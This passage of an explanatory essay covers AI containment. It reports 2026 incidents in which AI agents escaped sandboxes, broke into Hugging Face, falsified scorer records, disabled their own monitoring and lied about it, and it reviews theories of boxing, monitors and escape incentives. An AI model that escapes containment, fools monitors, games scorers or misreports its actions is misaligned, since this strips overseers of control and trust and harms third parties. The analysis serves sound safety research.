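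Mythos 5 did take some things outside its task into account, though. When the researchers added a line stating that it had reached a live computer on the public internet, it never published the software by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. It also obeyed a reminder to stay within the exercise 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. A rule could therefore become less effective as the model worked.

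The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real, but it almost never checked whether it had permission. It attacked or explored the company's site in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the model's instructions forbade it. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged by the research model's decision to stop, but the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, so the original outcome may have been luck.

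Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, and no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Slightly less reassuringly, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to researchers' questions, but in 27% when they told it that nobody overseeing the test would read the answer.

Anthropic also put newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. So a different AI in the same box would often have behaved better, though not reliably. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this experiment.

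### When the AI already has access

A box can't prevent harm that an AI does with access it was meant to have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so a box working as intended would have allowed the connection. Preventing those actions would have required better behaviour by the model or a different plan for the test.

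In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). A box that put the monitoring out of the agents' reach would have prevented this. Better goals might not have been enough, because an AI that wants to do what people intend can still misread an instruction. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

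One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. No restriction on its access would have prevented this, since an agent has to be able to answer questions about its work. The denial is also a different kind of failure from the earlier ones. Anthropic had found no concealment in its four incidents. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their records to fool the automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people.

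### Poor tests, greater ability or faulty goals

Some observers mainly blame the test environments. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls OpenAI's case more a story about containment than about an attacker, and thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

Anthropic's replays give this view some support. When the researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Neither change required stronger containment or retraining. But a poor test can't explain why some models behaved much worse than others in the same test.

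Another explanation is that models are becoming more capable, which Anthropic emphasised in April and OpenAI included among its security lessons in August. IT Brief New Zealand reports another OpenAI case that illustrates this. The company told a model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the public instructions for its task said to post them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then posted the results on the public website. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up. They may have been just as willing to leave, in which case they stayed contained because they weren't capable enough to get out.

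An AI's ability limits what it can do but doesn't explain why it tries. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the models it compared, yet Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. In a separate set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

The remaining explanation is that training gave the models faulty goals. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained and copied the original. The reward it received for this made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating became more common during the training that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. This is reward misspecification on a larger scale than the drug company's poisonous molecules, because the cheating the models learned carried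 over to attacks on other people's computers.

Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now regrets which of two versions of the model it chose. The version it rejected had been trained partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked it. Anthropic chose the other because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores seemed only slightly worse. Later experiments suggested that more training on accepting failure reduced biased reasoning.

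OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up combining the two explanations. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, very persistent models and the influence of other agents' messages. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as admitting both a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned". After its model posted results publicly, OpenAI changed both the model and its containment, training the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and adding a monitor that can pause its work.

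The AI's goals still matter most for what happens when a box fails. Fixing Anthropic's connection would have protected four sets of victims, but it would have left Mythos 5 just as ready to misuse the next opening. Anthropic would also have known less about this problem, since its tests before release had not revealed how serious it was.

### How the cases differ from the old thought experiment

Vinge's prisoner and the AI in Yudkowsky's role-plays wanted to get out, whereas the agents of 2026 sought outside access as a way to get a test result. The agents' behavior supports the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that an AI can have a reason to leave its box without disliking confinement. It also fits his 2001 warning that people who prepare for a resentful slave may overlook ordinary design errors.

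Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyse the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as more broadly interested in shared infrastructure or login details. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, they support Cotra's remark that agents sought better access because it might be generally useful.

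However, the agents' pursuit of power had limits. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the break-in didn't help with the test. Others gave up their own chance of a good score to gather information for the group, which a simple drive for self-preservation doesn't easily explain. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher for access, another vetoed the plan because it considered this manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

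The cases also partly support the second step, that no useful box holds reliably. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they needed for their work, so the weakness was in a part of the box that made it useful. Anthropic's open connection is evidence only that people make mistakes, since Claude didn't have to get past any safeguard to use it. Neither case tested a narrow boundary that had been proved secure, or an AI far more intelligent than its makers.

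In the 2026 cases, no AI talked a gatekeeper into letting it out, and in most of these tests no person was in a position to refuse. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and Anthropic discovered in August an incident that had happened in January. By contrast, the chemist in the drug company's box reads every file. The 2026 cases are therefore evidence about boxes that nobody was watching closely, and they can't be used to estimate how often an attentive person would give in.

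The closest thing to a persuaded gatekeeper was an AI monitor that Anthropic later used to check the record of Mythos 5's incident for reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The AI that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the Hugging Face records similarly often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Mythos 5 wasn't addressing the monitor, so a model that was trying to persuade one might be more successful.

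The cases don't test whether a rival's uncontained AI would make a good box pointless, or whether developers could give a superintelligence safe goals at the last moment. They also can't show whether any current AI is waiting for a better opportunity, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI with that plan would have stayed inside all of these boxes, so none of the reviews would have listed it.

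## Containment as an added layer of protection

In the Hugging Face attack, either a sound box or better goals would have protected the company. Cases like this are the reason for defence in depth, the use of several protective layers so that one failure is not enough to cause disaster. Someone who doubts that any box could hold a superintelligence for long can still want one around an AI whose makers have done their best to give it safe goals. People disagree about how much protection the box adds and whether it makes people careless about other safety measures.

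### Multiplying two chances

A simple formula expresses the argument for adding a box:

chance of disaster = chance of unsafe goals × chance the box fails, given unsafe goals

Suppose the drug company thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI has unsafe goals. The table compares four situations, using invented figures.

| Situation | Chance of unsafe goals | Chance the box fails, given unsafe goals | Chance of disaster |
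|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Good box | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Same box, far more capable AI | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Weak box, less careful developers | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The good box removes four-fifths of the risk without improving the AI's goals. But the box is more likely to fail as the AI becomes more capable, so the risk rises back towards 10%. The box might make almost no difference against a superintelligence.

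In the last row, the developers trust a weak box and take less care over the AI's goals, which leaves the company worse off than with no box. A box that fails half the time does net harm if it leads developers to more than double the chance of unsafe goals. A box that fails one time in five does net harm only if that chance grows more than fivefold, from 10% to over 50%. False confidence is therefore a stronger objection to weak boxes than to good ones. The company can guard against it by working on the AI's goals first, as if the box didn't exist, which is the order Arbital recommends.

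The condition "given unsafe goals" is essential because the company needs to know how often the box would fail against an AI that wanted to get out. It can only estimate this rate. Ten years of running ordinary software without a leak wouldn't establish it, because ordinary software doesn't search for leaks.

The formula also simplifies by treating every escape by an AI with unsafe goals as a disaster and leaving out accidents caused by an AI with safe goals. It covers only the company's own AI, so it does not address the objection that a rival may release an unsafe one.

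### The case for an imperfect box

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to escape confinement eventually, writing that "sooner or later, it will out" (quoted in Carlsmith, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*). He therefore treats capability control as a supplement to motivation selection. A box that will fail at some point can still protect people until then, but they need another safeguard in place before it fails.

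In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) thought that earlier proposals, including Yampolskiy's safe questions and Christiano's encrypted box, were too burdensome for a project with competitors. They argued that a less burdensome box, though less perfect, could still reduce the risk, mainly by making it safer to test an AI.

One example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that produce scores nobody could reach by ordinary play. A capable AI might exploit these bugs too, and then look for similar bugs in the computer that runs the game. Its developers would want to know about this tendency before giving the AI more important work. Testing for it could be dangerous, but running the test in a container reduces the risk.

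Testing in a box can therefore reduce both chances in the formula. Suppose the drug company's tests catch half of the cases in which the AI has unsafe goals, and the company fixes those goals. The chance of unsafe goals falls from 10% to 5%, and with the good box, the chance of disaster falls to 1%. This benefit is lost if the AI recognises the tests and behaves well until they are over.

Babcock and colleagues want a container for testing to protect its logs as well as block network access, so that a programmer who inspects the AI sees the computation it performed rather than a falsified record. The programmer should also be able to repeat any run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep separate experiments from communicating. In 2016, no available software met all of these requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build such software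 mostly from existing parts.

They sort containment by what it costs the developers:

- Light containment costs about as much as adopting a new software library. An off switch that people can easily reach is even cheaper.
- Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop.
- Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness. Restricting it to a few multiple-choice answers is an example.

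They thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016, but probably not for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. They saw heavy containment as a possible "gold standard" and wanted more research on what to do when it cost too much.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agreed with Vinge and Yudkowsky that containment isn't a long-term solution. They wanted it as a tool for developing AIs that learn what people value and help their makers find and fix faults. An AI that did both properly wouldn't need a box, but they thought developers were very unlikely to get this right on the first try. They also reported that, in the previous two years, people had found critical flaws in every major sandboxing product they examined.

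Even successful alignment training may leave a need for containment. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper that proposes software for isolating AI systems, cites research showing that if training leaves a language model any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can bring out that behaviour. The drug company might train its AI well and still face a poisoner who finds such a prompt. A box with a short list of permitted chemicals would limit what the poisoner could get from the AI, whatever the AI's usual goals.

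### Defences modelled on a reactor

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) collected more than 50 containment measures and arranged them like the defences of a nuclear power plant. He considers alignment the best solution and boxing an auxiliary one, mainly for AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

| Nuclear plant | AI |
|---|---|
| A reactor design that is safe without anyone's intervention | An AI design that fails safely |
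| Detectors that sense a rise in neutrons and drop rods into the reactor to stop the reaction | Limits on self-improvement, and circuit breakers that stop the AI when it starts to turn against its makers |
| A concrete structure around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
| An exclusion zone around the plant | Measures to stop an AI that has already escaped |

The comparison also indicates that Turchin expects containment to fail once an AI is superintelligent. Most of a plant's defences keep the chain reaction from running out of control, and the concrete offers weaker protection if they fail. In the same way, he wants the measures to keep an AI from becoming superintelligent.

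Turchin emphasizes catching a treacherous turn early. He argues that an AI can't hide its thoughts until it has thought of doing so, so its first thought of hiding them should be visible to anyone able to read its thoughts. The chance to catch it might last only a millisecond. Yudkowsky proposed his flight recorder for much the same reason.

Turchin thinks that even a box with all these layers would fail eventually, so he recommends using a very powerful AI only a limited number of times. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of having avoided one is about 90% after 1,000 uses, 37% after 10,000, and 0.005% after 100,000. A public chatbot that answers millions of questions a day couldn't operate under such a limit.

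The drug company might manage it by asking a powerful AI once for a much simpler program that searches for molecules, instead of asking for one molecule after another. The company could then use that program as often as it liked. Its engineers would have to check the program, but that might be easier than judging thousands of molecules.

The calculation assumes that every use carries the same small, independent risk. This is reasonable for accidental errors but not for an AI waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Such an AI would behave well on every use except the one that mattered most, and limiting the number of uses would help mainly by giving it fewer opportunities to choose from.

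### Options and motives

Carlsmith's division between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motives resembles Bostrom's two classes, but it makes clearer how the two kinds of control work together. An AI's options depend on its abilities and surroundings, and its motives determine how it ranks those options. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI goes rogue when it ranks its best option for doing so above its best option for cooperating.

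Suppose the drug designer values continued cooperation at 60 points, a successful escape at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It will try to escape if it thinks the chance of success is above 60%. The company can change this calculation in several ways:

- It can strengthen the box until the chance of success is below 60%.
- It can train the AI to dislike breaking rules. If this dislike takes 30 points off any attempt, the AI will try only if its chance of success is above 90%.
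- It can make cooperation more attractive, perhaps by promising the AI computing time for projects of its own. If this raises the value of cooperation to 80, the AI will try only if its chance of success is above 80%.

A box from which an escape attempt would succeed 70% of the time is too weak for the original AI, but strong enough for one that dislikes breaking rules. If the company built a stronger box, a weaker dislike of breaking rules would be enough.

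If the AI in the example values cooperation at 1 point and escape at 100, it will try to escape whenever its chance of success is above 1%, so the box has to provide nearly all the protection. Carlsmith finds rewards least promising for AIs like this, which have long-term goals and always want more resources. He is more hopeful about AIs that have short-term goals or that a limited amount of resources would satisfy.

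Carlsmith regards what he calls superhuman strategies, plans that people couldn't have thought of or couldn't recognise as harmful while an AI was carrying them out, as the central difficulty in limiting an AI's options. Stunting the AI can't solve this for a superintelligence, because an AI kept below human ability in important areas wouldn't be superintelligent. People could in principle make the AI's surroundings secure enough, but he expects them to need superhuman help to find every weakness. If that help came from AIs they couldn't trust, he thinks the situation would be "extremely dicey".

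He therefore sees the most promise in limiting the options of AIs that are not yet superintelligent. The ideal system would be too weak to overpower humanity while precautions were in place, but capable enough to help greatly with safety research. People could use its work to prepare for the next system. He thinks they will probably also need a mature science of shaping AIs' motives by the time they build a full superintelligence.

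Carlsmith thinks a box still has some value at that point, because making escape harder can affect a superintelligence's decision even if escape remains possible. In the example, an AI that needs a 90% chance of success will stay in a box that it has an 85% chance of escaping. But it requires such a high chance only because its motives are already fairly good.

### When one cause defeats several layers

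Adding layers reduces risk most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the drug company relies on a box, an automatic monitor and a chemist, and each would fail against a hostile AI 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a single problem defeats all three layers, and that otherwise each fails independently one time in nine. Each layer still fails 20% of the time, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But all three now fail together about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often.

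The monitor Anthropic used to check Mythos 5's record had a weakness of this kind, because it treated the model's own reasoning as true. The drug company could add a second monitor that checks only the AI's actions. It could also add a proven limit on which chemicals the AI can order, because a proof doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

Babcock and colleagues propose arranging the layers so that an AI can attack an outer one only after it has broken through those inside it. They would put alarms in the outer layers, where they would be harder for the AI to notice or disable, so people could shut it down before it got further. Their later guidelines recommend combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that no single flaw defeats all of them.

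These measures address flaws that the defences share. Greater intelligence is harder to address, because the same ability that helps an AI find a flaw in the software may also help it mislead the monitor and persuade the chemist. The calculation that multiplies 20% by itself three times is therefore least reliable for a superintelligence, the case in which people would most like to rely on it.

### Whether containment should come first

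Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks developers have their priorities in the wrong order. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X on 7 January 2026. In the same post, he compared alignment without enforceable limits to "asking nicely", according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He defines containment as the ability to set boundaries for an AI, restrict its agency and enforce the restrictions. This is broader than a box, since it could include limits on an AI that works on the open internet.

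His argument is persuasive for AIs that people can still restrain. Developers who discover a bad goal can stop the AI and retrain it only if it hasn't escaped their control. They can also check a limit more easily than a goal. But the argument doesn't show that limits would hold against a superintelligence. If they failed, people would depend on its goals, regardless of whether they had worked on limits or goals first.

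Suleyman largely avoids this problem because he does not want to build such a system. His "anti-goal" is a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own objectives and acts independently of people. He advocates "humanist superintelligence", which would solve particular problems in fields such as medicine without exceeding people at everything. Putting containment first makes more sense if a developer also builds only AIs it can contain, but the approach would then depend on other developers doing the same.

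In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In TRT Haber's *Microsoft*, a Turkish news report, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman describes the aim as an AI that is both subordinate and aligned.

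The rule that an AI should fail a task rather than exceed its limits requires the AI to care more about staying within those limits than about finishing. A box can block a forbidden route, but it can't make an AI prefer leaving the task unfinished to looking for another route. Accepting shutdown also depends on the AI's goals, and Arbital lists it as an unsolved problem for very capable agents.

OpenAI has seen how much this preference matters. Its models before the one that posted its results publicly "would simply stop and return to the user" when they met a restriction, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. Developers would have to train a more capable model to do the same, so Microsoft's plan for keeping AI under control includes a good deal of alignment.

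### Boxed AIs that check each other

Containment could also help people produce an aligned AI. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes putting several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and having them align themselves. People would never read what the superintelligences wrote, so the systems could not persuade a gatekeeper or pass a hidden trick to anyone outside.

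The AIs would communicate only through a shared record that works as follows:

1. An AI asks for changes to its own software or hardware, and the others judge whether each change would make it more likely to escape.
2. When the AI believes it is aligned, it submits a proof. The system automatically attaches a description of the AI's current state, which the AI can't edit.
3. The other AIs judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts.
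4. Each AI gains reputation for correct verdicts and loses it for wrong ones. It gains a great deal for exposing a hidden message, and the system destroys the AI that sent the message.
5. An AI goes free once it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

Negozio lets the largest group of AIs that usually agree with one another decide which verdicts are correct. The idea comes from a story about students who miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree, while liars who haven't prepared an answer probably won't.

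In the mathematical version, an honest AI gives the right verdict except for occasional random errors. Two honest AIs that each err 5% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. The honest group then becomes easy to identify as verdicts accumulate. With ten AIs and 500 verdicts, the chance of picking the wrong group is less than 0.5% under the proof's bound.

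The result depends heavily on that assumption about dishonest AIs, which rules out two strategies. Two AIs with the goal of getting every box opened could both accept every proof, so they would always agree without communicating. An AI could also judge honestly for years to build its reputation, then lie about the one proof that mattered, which is a treacherous turn.

Readers similarly objected that Christiano's genies might cooperate by predicting one another's choices. Negozio tries to prevent this by restricting the AIs' use of a large memory, so that they can't simulate each other. Detecting hidden messages is also harder than the proposal suggests, because Negozio treats an unreported message as one that nobody received, and an AI that received a useful message might not report it.

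The protocol also assumes that people can build secure boxes and make the superintelligences different enough from one another. Negozio acknowledges that using many boxes raises the overall risk of at least one escape, compared with trying to align a single system. If each box had an independent 5% chance of failing, ten boxes would have a 40% chance of at least one failure. No one would know at the start whether any of the AIs were aligned, so an early escape could be disastrous. The protocol is therefore worth considering only if the boxes are extremely reliable, a condition Yudkowsky thinks people can't meet.

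### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has adopted defence in depth for models it can already build. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face attack that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. It adjusts its mix of protections as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. During training, when OpenAI is least certain about a model's goals, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, its alignment matters more, because a model that works on a customer's computer needs access to that computer.

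Several barriers keep OpenAI's most advanced models off the live internet during training. Sandboxes limit what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers isolate the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment by trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

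AISI's experiments showed that a network that stops one model may not stop the next, and this testing addresses that problem. But it depends on the models trying their best, and Carlsmith warns that AIs helping to test an environment might deliberately leave weaknesses in it. OpenAI's tests are good evidence that a box resists models that make an honest effort, but weaker evidence about a model that would choose to hide a flaw.

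OpenAI also stopped some of its work twice. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Such pauses give developers time to repair containment, but they also depend on it, because they work only while the models are somewhere their developers can stop them.

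A central system can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but people or their monitors first have to notice a problem and decide to give the order. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity, so the whole process could take about an hour. This is a big improvement on July, when OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after it had ended.

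Thirty-five seconds is very fast for an agent that needs hours to break into a network, but it would be far too slow for an AI that thought as fast as Vinge's imagined prisoner.

### Who pays for the box

Developers may decide against strong containment because it takes too many resources. *the pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing ai* argues that encrypting a powerful AI would take so much extra computing that people are unlikely to do it in the coming years, if ever. If a box is inconvenient, the people using it may also weaken it. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would get around a container's limits by breaking something essential to its security.

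Ordinary containment is expensive too. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring.

A cost of this size can be well worth paying. Suppose the drug designer earns $1 billion a year, and a disaster would do $20 billion of damage. Without a box, a 10% yearly chance of disaster means an expected loss of $2 billion a year, twice what the AI earns. Suppose a good box cuts the chance to 2%, and so the expected loss to $400 million. Even if the box also cuts earnings by a fifth, to $800 million, they still exceed the expected loss by $400 million a year.

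The company might choose differently if other people would bear most of the damage. Suppose it would have to pay only $2 billion of the $20 billion. Its earnings minus its own expected loss would be $800 million without the box and $760 million with it. Leaving the box out would make the company $40 million better off but raise everyone else's expected loss by $1.44 billion.

Competition adds to this pressure. A rival that skips the expense can release its products sooner. Turchin notes that boxing is only a local solution because some developers may refuse to use it. During OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. If containment were cheaper, developers would be less tempted to skimp on it, which is one reason Babcock and colleagues wanted research on it. Liability laws could also help by making developers pay for more of the damage they cause.

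Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now want AI companies to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, as MIRI found when it considered a treaty. But if it worked, no company would lose business by keeping its AI contained, and AIs would be less likely to become too intelligent for their containment to hold.
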